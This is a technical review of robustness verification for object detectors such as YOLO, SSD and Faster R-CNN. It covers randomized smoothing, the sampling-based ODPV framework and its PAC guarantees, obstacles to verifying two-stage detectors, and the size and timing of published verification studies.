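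Smoothing treats the detector as a black box, so it doesn't need to analyze NMS. *Detection as Regression* (2020) adds random noise to an image many times, runs the detector on each copy and takes the median of each box coordinate. The median changes slowly as the input changes, so the method can certify upper and lower limits for each coordinate. It then finds the box within those limits that has the lowest IoU with the true box. It certifies a class label only if the upper and lower limits for the label coincide.

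The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, not to the original network. Lébé and colleagues report that a single smoothed detection took 2,000 runs of the network, which would be hard to fit into the time a car has to react.

### Detectors that need no NMS

Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression. YOLOv10 and the family based on DETR, an attention-based detector, are trained to make one prediction per object, so in normal use there should be no duplicates to delete. A verifier doesn't need to encode the algorithm that DETR's training uses to match predictions to true objects. As *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* points out, the matching needs the true objects and therefore doesn't run when the detector is in use.

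Vina reports in *Why Ultralytics YOLO26 removes NMS and how that changes deployment* that Ultralytics launched YOLO26 on 14 January 2026 with inference that needs no NMS. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis based on the official benchmarks, reports that the detector is faster and more accurate than its predecessors. Detectors can therefore avoid NMS without losing accuracy.

Returning every box above the score threshold would simplify verification considerably. Proving that some raw box is always correct would then also prove that the final output contains a correct box. The competition's kind of property would describe what the user sees, if it also covered the box's position. The spurious-box check would no longer be too strict, because no later step could delete a box that passes the threshold.

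Training discourages duplicate boxes, but no code removes them, and a perturbation might raise a second box on the same object above the score threshold. To rule this out, a verifier would have to prove that at most one box per object can pass the threshold. The network's outputs are also harder to bound where it relies on attention.

YOLO26 has two prediction heads. According to the Ultralytics documentation, the default head needs NMS, and users have to switch NMS off to get the other one. A proof for the NMS-free head would not cover a detector running with the default settings, so an engineer would have to check which head is in use.

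Removing NMS doesn't prevent every attack that slows the system down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes an attack called TrackFlood on YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the fast DETR-type detector RT-DETR. The attack left the detectors' speed unchanged but slowed the tracker, the program that follows objects from one frame to the next.

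## Can random sampling certify a full-size YOLO?

The safe-set check needs an interval for every number the network outputs. Bound propagation can compute these intervals for small networks, but Liu and colleagues expect even its basic form to need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network that takes 640 × 640 pixel images. Their framework, ODPV (Object Detection Probabilistic Verification), therefore estimates the intervals from random samples. It treats the network as a black box, feeding it noisy images and recording the raw outputs.

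The procedure has three parts:

1. Run the network on random images from the perturbation set and build a box-shaped region around the outputs.
2. Use the safe-set condition to check whether a correct box survives NMS for every output in the region.
3. If the check fails, take the output that broke it and test whether the network can really produce it. If not, cut it out of the region and check again.

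Part 2 is a deterministic proof about the region. Parts 1 and 3 rely on samples, so the final verdict is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with confidence 1 − β, the property holds for at least a fraction 1 − α of inputs. ODPV certifies the original detector, whereas randomized smoothing certifies what *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls a "noise-averaged" model.

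### Two batches of samples

The first batch of noisy images sets the shape of the region. For each output j, ODPV records vⱼ, the largest change from the original image's output Fⱼ(x₀) that it sees in the batch. The second batch sets the size. ODPV looks for the smallest factor c that makes the region large enough to contain every output from this batch:

Z = { y : |yⱼ − Fⱼ(x₀)| ≤ c·vⱼ for every output j }

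For example, a network might have only two outputs, a score and a width. In the first batch, the score changes by at most 0.04 and the width by at most 3 pixels. One image in the second batch changes the score by 0.03 and the width by 3.3 pixels, which are 0.75 and 1.1 times those maxima. If no other image gives a higher ratio, c is 1.1, and the region allows changes of up to 0.044 in the score and 3.3 pixels in the width.

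A single unusual output therefore stretches the region in every direction. This matters because a full YOLO has more than two million outputs (25,200 candidate boxes with 85 numbers each). With a large first batch, fewer outputs in the second are unexpected. Liu and colleagues use 30,000 images in the first batch and 5,000 in the second.

### Why the sample count ignores image size

Only the second batch has a required minimum size:

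N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the three terms are 1,381.6, 2 and 1,059.7, so 2,444 images are enough. Then, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of the images in the chosen distribution give an output inside the region.

The formula contains neither the number of pixels nor the number of outputs. The second batch estimates only c, and each image contributes only its largest ratio to that estimate. If the batch includes at least one of the 1% of images with the highest ratios, c is large enough to cover the other 99%. The chance that N random images all miss that 1% is 0.99 to the power N, regardless of image size.

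ODPV's count of 2,444 images is cautious. By this direct argument, 688 images would bring the chance below 0.001, and 2,444 bring it to about 2 in 100 billion. The formula requires more because it comes from the scenario approach, a general theory of optimisation from random samples in which the required number of samples grows with the number of unknowns. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) likewise describes the guarantee as holding except on a set of limited probability. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) quotes a newer formula for convex problems that gives 1,582 images for one unknown.

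The argument works only if the first batch fixes every vⱼ before the second batch begins. If the same batch were used both to set the vⱼ and to compute the ratios, no ratio could exceed 1, so c could never correct a maximum that was too low.

### Testing whether a suspect output is real

The region contains many combinations of outputs that the network never produces, so when the NMS check fails, ODPV has to determine whether the suspect output y is reachable. The distance from y to the nearest sampled output isn't enough to determine this. With two million outputs, even two real output vectors usually lie far apart, so a reachable y may be far from every sample.

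ODPV first measures what is normal for real outputs. It takes 3,000 of them, compares each with ten others, and notes the distance B to the nearest and A to the farthest. The constant C is the largest value of B/(A − B) that it finds. It then measures the nearest and farthest distances from y to 2,000 fresh samples and computes

d = max( (B − C·(A − B)) / (1 + 2C), 0 )

Suppose the calibration gives a nearest distance of 9 and a farthest of 12, so C = 9/3 = 3. If the suspect also has distances of 9 and 12, then d is 0, the suspect looks like a real output, and the verdict is "unsafe". If its distances are 30 and 33, then d is (30 − 9)/7 = 3, and ODPV removes a ball of radius 3 around the suspect.

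The divisor accounts for suspects that are close to a real output but don't match it. Moving a point by d can raise its nearest distance by at most d and lower its farthest distance by at most d, so the numerator changes by at most (1 + 2C)d.

The removed ball may still contain some reachable outputs. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high confidence, at most a fraction α of the inputs produce these outputs, so each cut adds another α to the fraction that may fail. They make at most one cut, because the first brings most of the benefit. That cut raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the network and the noise level.

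The solver can also apply a cut to only some of the outputs, such as those that describe one box. This cut removes a larger region than a ball of the same radius in the full output space, so the proof holds for a reimplementation only if it measures d on those same outputs.

### The guarantee in full

Let G be the true box and x a random image from the chosen distribution over the perturbation set. If ODPV returns "safe" after at most T cuts, then

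P( some box kept by NMS has G's class and an IoU of at least τ with G ) > 1 − (1 + T)α

This holds with confidence at least

1 − β − T·(β + 2(1 − δ)^M)

where M is the number of fresh samples for each suspect and δ is a constant from the proof. The calibration must also be large enough, which the 3,000 outputs satisfy easily. With α = β = 0.0099, T = 1, M = 2,000 and δ = 1/200, both numbers come to just over 98%. The calibration can reuse images from part 1, so the total is 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 samples per object.

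The first 98% means that the detector may miss the object in up to 2 of every 100 noisy versions of the photograph. A detector that only just met this standard on every frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second would miss the object about once every 1.7 seconds.

The second 98% refers to the sampling. An unlucky draw can produce a certificate whose stated share is wrong, and this may happen in up to 2% of runs. For the 527 objects in the main experiment, the guarantee would allow about ten such certificates on average.

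Higher confidence requires relatively few extra images because β appears only inside a logarithm. Dividing β by 527, to cover all the objects at once, adds about 1,270 images to the minimum for the second batch. Reducing the share of failures, α, requires many more. For α = 0.000001 and β = 0.001, the formula requires about 43 million images.

### Results on eight YOLO networks

Liu and colleagues tested the medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 from Ultralytics. They used 100 random validation images, containing 527 objects, from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. They added uniform noise that changed each pixel value independently by up to 1/255 or 2/255. When they allowed larger changes, they found counterexamples after very few samples.

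To evaluate the certificates, they drew another million noisy images for each object. They don't define "robust" precisely for this test, but it appears to mean that the detector didn't lose the object in any of the million images. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and totals for a required IoU of 0.5. "Later failures" are certified objects that were classed as not robust in the million-image test.

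| Network | Certified at 1/255 | Later failures | Certified at 2/255 | Later failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 360 | 2 | 313 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 348 | 0 | 311 | 0 |
| YOLOv5m | 345 | 5 | 319 | 1 |
| YOLOv5x | 368 | 1 | 338 | 1 |
| YOLOv8m | 370 | 4 | 343 | 4 |
| YOLOv8x | 366 | 0 | 333 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 350 | 5 | 324 | 2 |
| YOLO11x | 374 | 4 | 325 | 2 |

ODPV certified 65% to 71% of the objects at a radius of 1/255 and 59% to 65% at 2/255. Most of the objects it did not certify had also failed the million-image test. Of the objects that passed that test, ODPV certified at least 94% at 1/255 and at least 85% at 2/255.

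Between 26% and 33% of the objects failed the test at 1/255, which seems high for noise of a single grey level. The networks probably missed many of these objects in the original photographs. Liu and colleagues picked their images at random, whereas the IoUCert experiments used runway images that the detector already got right.

The framework also worked on 40 images from the team's own autonomous vehicles. With YOLO11x and noise of one third and two thirds of a grey level, no certified object failed the later test. In the small spurious-box experiment, 92% of the robust cases were certified under Gaussian noise, the same as under uniform noise, and 86% under salt-and-pepper noise, which changes a few scattered values.

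The theory allows any distribution that can supply independent samples. But each distribution needs its own run, because a certificate for uniform noise doesn't carry over to Gaussian noise, let alone to rain or glare.

### Comparing sample counts

Liu and colleagues compare ODPV with two earlier sampling approaches: the scenario approach, which they abbreviate as RCPN, and DeepPAC, which fits linear equations to the network's local behaviour. The last row of the table is a simple pass-or-fail test that they don't include in their comparison.

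| Method | What the samples must establish | Samples for 98% share, 98% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODPV | one scale factor, plus one cut | 37,000 |
| Scenario approach | an IoU bound for each of 25,200 candidate boxes | 11.6 million |
| DeepPAC | a linear model with an input for every pixel value | 123 million |
| Scenario approach | a bound for each raw output | about 1 billion |
| Pass-or-fail test | whether the object survives | 194 |

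DeepPAC needs more samples as the image grows, and its linear programs would have more than 10¹² variables. Liu and colleagues therefore ran only the scenario approach, with a million samples. They calculate that this lowers its guarantee from 98% to 86% of inputs. ODPV was still four to ten times faster than the scenario approach.

The guarantee concerns whether a correct box survives NMS, which we can test by running the complete detector, including NMS, on random images. A detector that failed on more than 2% of them would have less than a 2% chance of passing 194 independent draws in a row. So 194 successes in a row establish, with 98% confidence, that the detector passes on at least 98% of such images, without requiring a region, solver or safe set.

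The same calculation applies to the million images used for evaluation. If an object survives all of them, with 98% confidence it fails on at most about 4 images in a million, which is a much stronger guarantee than the certificate being evaluated.

The comparison with the scenario approach is therefore less impressive than the sample counts suggest. The scenario approach needs 11.6 million samples because it bounds each of 25,200 candidate boxes separately, although the property concerns only whether one correct box remains. Liu and colleagues themselves describe how to use the scenario approach to bound a single quantity, which could be the IoU of the best surviving box.

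ODPV does have a practical advantage over the short test, because it is more cautious. An object that fails on one image in a thousand would pass the 194-image test 82% of the time. In the main experiment, ODPV certified at most 3% of the objects that had failed the million-image test. It is more cautious because the NMS check must succeed on every output in ODPV's region, including outputs that no sample reached. The 98% guarantee doesn't measure this extra margin.

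### What random noise almost never finds

When a result covers 98% of inputs in a space with this many dimensions, the remaining 2% can contain every attack.

A toy example is a score that adds up the 1,228,800 values of a 640 × 640 colour image. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by 1,228,800ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε raises some values and lowers others, so most of the changes cancel. The standard deviation of the sum is ε × √(1,228,800/3), or 640ε. Even the largest shift in a million random images would be only about 3,200ε, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's. A region based on such samples would be far too narrow to cover the worst case.

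An attacker could use an image that is just slightly brighter than the original, and random sampling would never encounter it. The chance that uniform noise raises all 1,228,800 input values by at least half of ε is one quarter to the power 1,228,800, a decimal with almost 740,000 zeros after the point. Bound propagation covers all such images automatically.

Liu and colleagues also ran PGD, a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, for 20 steps on each object and measured the difference between the IoU it reached and the certified minimum IoU. With a required IoU of 0.5, the average difference was 0.42 to 0.53, compared with 0.47 to 0.62 for the scenario approach. They interpret the smaller difference as a sign of tighter bounds.

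That interpretation would be right if the certified minimum always lay below the attack's result, but the main comparison uses absolute differences, which don't show which value is lower. In a smaller study of different NMS settings, the plots are labeled "ODPV (Ours) - PGD", and the averages are all positive, between 0.07 and 0.16. If the label describes a subtraction, the attack pushed the IoU of at least some objects below their certified minimum, which a deterministic lower bound would rule out.

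The scenario approach's results support the same conclusion. Its bound comes from the worst of a million random images. A gradient attack should normally find something worse, but a difference of 0.5 in IoU means that sampling random noise greatly underestimates what an attacker can do.

Liu and colleagues say that they are concerned with realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, and that demanding robustness to every input often makes networks perform much worse. A small failure rate may be acceptable for random noise, but it offers little reassurance if someone chooses the pixels deliberately. For security-critical uses, *LipNeXt* (2026) rejects even randomized smoothing, whose certificates are typically wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

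### Are the certificates unsound?

Brückner and colleagues claim that the method gives "unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They make this claim in one sentence of their discussion of related work and offer no counterexample, derivation or experiment to support it.

The charge is correct if a certificate is supposed to mean that no image in the perturbation set loses the object. In the results above, ODPV issued 5,487 certificates across the eight networks and two radii, and 32 of them were for objects that later failed under random noise alone.

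These failures are consistent with the PAC guarantee, which permits up to 20,000 failures in a million images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PAC methods can't give deterministic guarantees, but argue that sampling is currently the most practical way to verify YOLO in a reasonable time. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) defends the same compromise for large segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a statement that holds only for most inputs should count as a "certificate".

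The experiments don't fully confirm the PAC guarantee either. Liu and colleagues report that more than 98% of certified objects were robust and call the low rate of false certificates consistent with theory. But that percentage is the share of objects with no failures, while the guarantee limits how often each object may fail, so the two figures could differ widely in either direction.

Another reason for doubt is that the printed NMS algorithm leaves out rival boxes whose class is certain, as the previous section explained. Nobody has shown that the code has the same gap, but if it does, ODPV could certify an object that NMS deletes in most of the noisy images. That would make the certificates unsound even in the PAC sense, and it could happen on a network of any size.

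For small ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues also describe a deterministic way to test a suspect output. It replaces each unstable ReLU with linear bounds and computes a minimum distance between the suspect output and any reachable output, so a cut never removes a reachable output. They tried it with formal verification on a six-layer runway network from Cohen and colleagues, and the cuts raised the certified IoU. This version is sound if the initial region also comes from sound bounds.

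Liu and colleagues could test the PAC guarantee directly for the full-size networks with their existing data, by publishing how many of the million images failed for each certified object. Counts well above 20,000 for more than about 2% of the objects would be strong evidence against the guarantee.

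## What stands in the way of verifying two-stage detectors?

All the proofs and certificates so far concern single-stage detectors. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN has the same kinds of layers, but the boxes from its first network determine which features its second network receives. Any uncertainty about those boxes therefore makes the second network's input uncertain.

The table shows how Faster R-CNN processes a 1,000 × 600 pixel image. Most of the numbers come from Ren and colleagues, but the cut to 6,000 boxes comes from Bodla and colleagues.

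| Step | What the detector does | Trouble for a verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | scores and decodes nine anchor boxes at each of about 60 × 40 positions, roughly 20,000 in all | nothing new |
| Rank | keeps the 6,000 boxes with the highest scores | the list can change within the perturbation set |
| First NMS | deletes boxes that overlap a better one by more than 0.7, then keeps the best 300 | the survivors depend on both scores and overlaps |
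| Crop | cuts out the features inside each proposal and shrinks them to a fixed size | the position of the crop depends on the image |
| Second head | classifies each crop and corrects its box | up to 300 runs, all on uncertain features |
| Final NMS | removes duplicates class by class | the same as in a single-stage detector |

The first step causes no new trouble because Faster R-CNN decodes offsets much as SSD does, so a verifier can use IoUCert's exact decoding.

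### Which proposals survive?

A proposal can drop off the list even if its own score and position never change, because enough other boxes may overtake it. Given bounds on every box's score, a box certainly makes the top 6,000 if fewer than 6,000 others have an upper bound at or above its lower bound. It certainly misses the list if at least 6,000 others have a lower bound above its upper bound. With loose bounds, many of the 20,000 boxes will meet neither condition.

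The first NMS is less of a problem than it looks. The safe-set argument of Liu and colleagues applies to it too. With an overlap limit of 0.7, if NMS removes a proposal that matches the object exactly, the box it keeps instead must have an IoU of at least 0.7 with the object. NMS can therefore replace a good proposal only with a fairly good one, although the cut to 300 proposals could still remove both.

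But this argument doesn't establish where the surviving proposal is. If an object is 160 pixels wide and a proposal has three correct edges, an IoU of 0.7 allows the fourth edge to be 48 pixels too far in or 68 pixels too far out. That is a range of about seven cells on the feature map, where each cell stands for 16 pixels.

### An uncertain edge on a small grid

The cropping step must turn proposals of any size into inputs of one size. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) does this by dividing the proposal's window on the feature map into a fixed grid of sub-windows, typically 7 × 7, and keeping the largest value in each. A toy version with two rows, six columns and two sub-windows shows what happens when an edge is uncertain.

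| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The proposal covers both rows and starts at column 1. In the original image, its right edge is at pixel 80, the end of column 4. Suppose images in the perturbation set can put this edge anywhere between pixels 64 and 96. The detector rounds the edge to the nearest column border, so there are three possible crops, ending at column 3, 4 or 5. If a crop is an odd number of columns wide, its two halves share the middle column.

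| Right edge | Left half | Right half | Left output | Right output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | columns 1–2 | columns 2–3 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | columns 1–2 | columns 3–4 | 4 | 6 |
| 96 | columns 1–3 | columns 3–5 | 4 | 9 |

The right half's output can now depend on eight cells (columns 2 to 5) instead of four, and only column 3 is in the right half for all three crops. A verifier that handles all three crops at once gets an upper bound of 9, the largest value in any of the eight cells. Its lower bound is 2, the largest value in column 3, although the real output is never below 4.

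Now suppose the perturbation also changes every feature by up to 0.1. If the crop stayed in place, the right output would lie in [5.9, 6.1]. With the moving edge, the interval is [1.9, 9.1], which is 36 times as wide.

The next layer inherits this. Suppose the second head computes a score of

right output − ½ × left output − 1

and the score has to stay positive. With a fixed crop it is at least 5.9 − 2.05 − 1 = 2.85. With the wide interval the bound falls to 1.9 − 2.05 − 1 = −1.15, so the verdict is "unknown". The property does hold, though. Checking the three crops one at a time gives a worst case of at least 3.9 − 2.05 − 1 = 0.85.

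In a real detection head, the effect adds up over many more values. With VGG-16, each crop has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 values, and every neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of them all. Moving one edge of the proposal also moves the borders between sub-windows, so the uncertainty spreads beyond the cells near that edge.

He, Gkioxari and colleagues (2017), in *Mask R-CNN*, removed the rounding because it misaligned the crop with the image. Their version reads the feature map at exact positions, four per sub-window, and interpolates between neighbouring cells. This gets rid of the jumps but creates a different difficulty. Along one axis, the value a fraction a of the way between features f₁ and f₂ is

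f₁ + a·(f₂ − f₁)

Both a and the features depend on the image, so the verifier has to relax their product, as it does for the areas in the IoU condition. It also can't check the possible crops one by one, because there are infinitely many.

One variant of Mask R-CNN reintroduces a discontinuity because it computes feature maps at several resolutions and picks one according to the proposal's size. A proposal near a size threshold may therefore get its features from either of two maps. This variant also passes 1,000 proposals to the second stage instead of 300.

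### Errors that ought to cancel

The second head outputs offsets relative to the proposal, as SSD and YOLO do relative to an anchor box. The exact decoding in IoUCert requires a fixed reference box, but the proposal can change when the input is perturbed.

Suppose an object's centre is at pixel 200 and the proposal's centre varies between 196 and 204. An ideal second head would correct every error by shifting the box by between −4 and +4 pixels, so the final centre would always be 200. But interval arithmetic adds the range of shifts to the range of proposal centres and returns [192, 208], which is twice as wide as the proposal's range.

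Linear bounds such as CROWN's can in principle preserve this kind of cancellation, as they did for the imaginary network that slides its box. To do so here, they would have to stay tight enough to be useful through the ranking, the NMS and the crop, and I don't expect that from current relaxations.

### No complete proof so far

A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to late 2026 found no formal verification of a complete detector from the R-CNN family. Elboher and colleagues list Faster R-CNN among the state-of-the-art methods, and Cohen and colleagues cite the original R-CNN, but both verify small networks that output a single box. The detection benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* is also single-stage.

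Lébé and colleagues wanted an architecture whose sensitivity they could limit layer by layer. They considered two-stage detectors but rejected them because the proposals and the region pooling are "harder to control". They don't explain why, but rounding is one likely reason. If a tiny shift of an edge can change a pooled value from 6 to 9, no finite limit on amplification holds for that step.

Certificates do exist for smoothed versions of two-stage detectors. *Detection as Regression* reports a guaranteed average precision of 1.54% for Faster R-CNN and 1.67% for Mask R-CNN, compared with 4.21% for YOLOv3.

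### Fixing the proposals

An obvious shortcut is to compute the proposals once, for the original image, and verify only the second head on those crops. Researchers have used the same shortcut in training and in attacks. In one of their training schemes, Ren and colleagues treat the proposals as fixed boxes, ignoring that their coordinates are also network outputs. This scheme gave results close to those of their usual one and cut training time by 25–50%. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on Faster R-CNN, holds the surviving proposals constant during each step of its search and recomputes them for the next.

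Neither use needs the shortcut to be exact. An attacker can run the complete detector on the finished image to see whether the attack worked. A proof that uses the shortcut can't be checked this way, and it would cover images for which the detector produces different proposals from those the shortcut assumes.

A proof that treats the regions as fixed would be valid for a detector whose regions don't depend on the image. Girshick's Fast R-CNN takes a list of regions as a second input alongside the image. If a map or a radar supplied that list, the crops would stay in the same place when the image was perturbed, and a verifier could treat the second-stage head as an ordinary network. In practice, Fast R-CNN got its regions from an algorithm that analysed the same image, so a perturbation could change them too.

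Engineers could also redesign the detector so that its crops come from a fixed list. Every possible crop would then be known in advance, though not which 300 the ranking selects. When Ren and colleagues used the anchor boxes themselves as proposals, without the first network's corrections and without retraining the second head, mean average precision fell from 56.8% to 52.1%. In another test, they left out the first NMS and passed on 6,000 proposals, which gave 55.2%. This removes one obstacle to verification but produces 20 times as many crops.

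### Checking every crop in a range

The toy grid suggests a more general method, splitting the query by crop, much as branch and bound splits it by the sign of a neuron. Rounding helps by keeping the number of crops finite. An edge whose range is shorter than 16 pixels can round to at most two positions, so a proposal with four such edges has at most 2⁴ = 16 crops.

For 300 proposals, that makes up to 4,800 queries on the second head, each with 25,088 uncertain inputs. The real number would be higher, because more than 300 boxes may be able to reach the list. The verifier also can't skip the proposals that miss the object, because their corrected boxes take part in the final NMS, where a badly placed box could delete the good one.

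### The runway landing cascade

Cohen and colleagues discuss a landing system, proposed by the company Daedalean, that poses the same problem in a much simpler form. A detector finds the runway, the system crops the image around the predicted box, and a second network locates the runway's four corners in the crop. There is only one crop, with no ranking or NMS between the networks.

Cohen and colleagues verified a detector for the first stage. For the second, they took results from Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), who verified networks that find such key points. They then combined the two by taking the smaller tolerated perturbation:

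| Perturbation | Share of images proved | Detector | Key-point network | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White noise | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

They call this a "naive combination", and it doesn't prove anything about the whole system. Write D(x) for the box that the detector returns for image x, and K for the key-point network. The second-stage result says that K(crop(x, b₀)) is correct for every x in the perturbation set, where b₀ is one fixed box. The system computes K(crop(x, D(x))), and D(x) changes with x. The missing proof is that

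K(crop(x, b)) is correct for every x in the set and every box b that the detector may return

The tolerated noise of 10⁻⁸ is far too small to cover the pixel changes caused by a moving crop. For example, if the runway and the grass differ in brightness by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system interpolates, sliding the crop by a hundredth of a pixel changes pixels along the runway's edge by about 0.003, which is 300,000 times the tolerated noise.

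IoU is also the wrong property to verify here, because the crop passed to the second network must contain the whole runway. A box with an IoU of 0.5 may cover only half the runway, and the crop then leaves out some of the corners unless the system adds a generous margin. Containment is easier to verify than IoU because it only requires a limit on each edge.

The share of images on which both networks succeed can also be lower than either percentage. If each network succeeds on 80% of the images, both may succeed on only 60%, and the two studies may not have used the same images.

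For white noise, the combined figure can probably be justified. The detector's box stayed within a few pixels of the runway at a noise level of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the box's range of movement shrinks roughly in proportion to the noise, the box moves by less than a thousandth of a pixel at 10⁻⁸. A system that rounds the crop to whole pixels would then almost always cut out the same region for every image in the set, which could be confirmed from the coordinate intervals. If b₀ is the only possible box, the second-stage result is what the proof requires, provided that it was obtained on that crop.

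At larger perturbations, the verifier would have to check several crops. If each of a crop's four edges can land on three different pixels, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible crops. For each crop, cropping and resizing is a fixed linear operation, which the verifier can add as a layer before the key-point network. Eighty-one queries per image is a lot, but it looks feasible for a network that existing tools can already handle.

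## How large are the detectors verified so far, and how long does a verdict take?

The largest conventional detector with formal proofs is the SSD network that Brückner and colleagues verified. It has 11.3 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and takes images of 128 × 128 pixels. Cohen and colleagues used images of up to 256 × 256 pixels, but their network outputs only one box. Full-size YOLO networks take images of 640 × 640 pixels, 25 times as many pixels as the SSD network, and so far have only guarantees based on sampling.

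In the table, a range of times covers different perturbation sizes, or different networks in the last row.

| Study | Detector | Input | Parameters | Boxes | Perturbation | Guarantee | Hardware | Time limit | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | digits | 90 × 90 | 2.0 million | 1 | noise, brightness, contrast | proof | CPU | none given | only in a graph |
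| Cohen and colleagues | runways | 256 × 256 | 16.9 million | 1 | noise, brightness, contrast | proof | CPU | none given | only in a graph |
| Elboher and colleagues | digits | 90 × 90 | 2.0 million | 1 | noise | proof or counterexample | not stated | 5 min | 2.73 s |
| Elboher and colleagues | runways | 224 × 224 | 16.9 million | 1 | noise | proof or counterexample | not stated | 5 min | 1.61 s |
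| Elboher and colleagues | traffic signs | 64 × 64 | 2.0 million | 1 | noise | proof or counterexample | not stated | 5 min | not stated |
| Brückner and colleagues | SSD | 128 × 128 | 11.3 million | not stated | brightness, contrast | proof or counterexample | GPU | 30 min | 4–886 s |
| Brückner and colleagues | YOLOv2 (competition network) | 52 × 52 | not stated | 845 | brightness, contrast | proof or counterexample | GPU | 30 min | 1–39 s |
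| Brückner and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny | 64 × 64 | 8.7 million | 60 | brightness, contrast, blur | proof or counterexample | GPU | 30 min | 3–115 s |
| Brückner and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 8.7 million | 240 | brightness, contrast, blur | proof or counterexample | GPU | 30 min | 6–593 s |
| Liu and colleagues | eight YOLO networks | 640 × 640 | not stated | 25,200 | random noise | 98% of inputs, 98% confidence | 8 GPUs | none given | 43–147 s |

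The times can't be compared directly because the machines differ too much. Cohen and colleagues used a 20-core Intel server processor with 64 GB of memory and mention no GPU. Brückner and colleagues used a 16-core AMD processor with 192 GB of memory and a recent Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU. Liu and colleagues used a server with eight older Nvidia V100 GPUs and 503 GB of memory. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether their times are per object or per image, which matters because their images contain about five objects on average.

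The table omits the two 2025 studies that use ImageStars and branch-free intervals.

### Why the parameter count misleads

By parameter count, the one-box runway network is larger than the SSD network. Cohen and colleagues published its layer sizes, from which we can work out where the parameters are:

| Layer | Parameters | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 896 | 524,288 |
| Second convolution | 18,496 | 262,144 |
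| Third convolution | 73,856 | 131,072 |
| First fully connected layer | 16,777,344 | 128 |
| Second fully connected layer | 16,512 | 128 |
| Output | 516 | 4 |

The first convolution has 32 filters with 28 parameters each. Each filter slides over the image and produces a value at 128 × 128 positions, so the layer has only 896 parameters but more than half a million neurons. The first fully connected layer has only 128 neurons, but each has a separate weight for all 131,072 values from the layer before.

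A verifier has to bound the network's neurons, and each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds error. In this network, the convolutions contain almost all the ReLUs but only about half a percent of the parameters, while 99% of the parameters belong to a layer with 128 neurons.

The two YOLOv3-tiny networks differ by less than 0.04% in parameter count, because a convolution has the same number of weights whatever the image size, but their verification times differ widely. With a brightness change of 0.1, the mean time was 20 seconds at 64 × 64 pixels and 191 seconds at 128 × 128, more than nine times as long for four times as many pixels. The comparison is imperfect because Brückner and colleagues trained the networks separately and cropped the smaller images.

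In the experiments of Elboher and colleagues, the network with 16.9 million parameters was even faster on average than the one with 2.0 million.

Some of the published sizes are also doubtful. Elboher and colleagues list 16,887,104 parameters for the runway network before its output layer, which is the sum of the first five rows above. That number fits 256 × 256 pixel images, but the same layers would have about 13.0 million parameters at the 224 × 224 pixels they list. They list the same count for their traffic-sign network as for their digit network, although this architecture would have only about 1.05 million parameters on 64 × 64 colour images. Either the image sizes or the parameter counts must be wrong.

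The number of unstable neurons, which may need splitting, would be a better measure of difficulty, but none of the four studies reports it.

### Branches and the time for each one

Brückner and colleagues approximate the running time of branch and bound as

time ≈ number of branches × (time for bound propagation + time for the IoU bound)

Their branch counts are totals for 50 images, so dividing by 50 gives the average per image. An average of 1 means that the verifier never had to split. These are the results for brightness changes:

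| Brightness change | SSD: branches | SSD: mean time | YOLOv2: branches | YOLOv2: mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 29 s | 1.2 | 3.7 s |
| 0.05 | 24 | 405 s | 6.2 | 13 s |
| 0.1 | 41 | 731 s | 13 | 24 s |
| 0.3 | 24 | 458 s | 22 | 39 s |
| 0.5 | 12 | 222 s | 5.7 | 10 s |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 11 s | 1.1 | 1.2 s |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 s | 1.0 | 0.8 s |

Verification time first rises with the size of the perturbation, then falls. When the perturbation is tiny, most neurons stay on one side of zero, and a single round of bound propagation is usually enough. When it is huge, the detector fails so badly that the verifier soon finds a counterexample. The slowest queries are in between, where the property only just holds or only just fails.

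At a brightness change of 0.1, SSD took about 31 times as long to verify as YOLOv2. It needed 3.2 times as many branches, and each branch took about 9.5 times as long (18 seconds instead of 1.9). A faster GPU would reduce the time per branch but not the number of branches.

Forty branches is very few for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The SSD queries at this size needed only about four levels of splitting on average. Fixing the signs of four neurons would barely change the bounds, so the verifier probably split the range of brightness values instead, which narrows every neuron's interval at once. This works because a brightness change has only one degree of freedom. White noise on a 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152, so we can infer little from the times in the table about how long verification against white noise would take.

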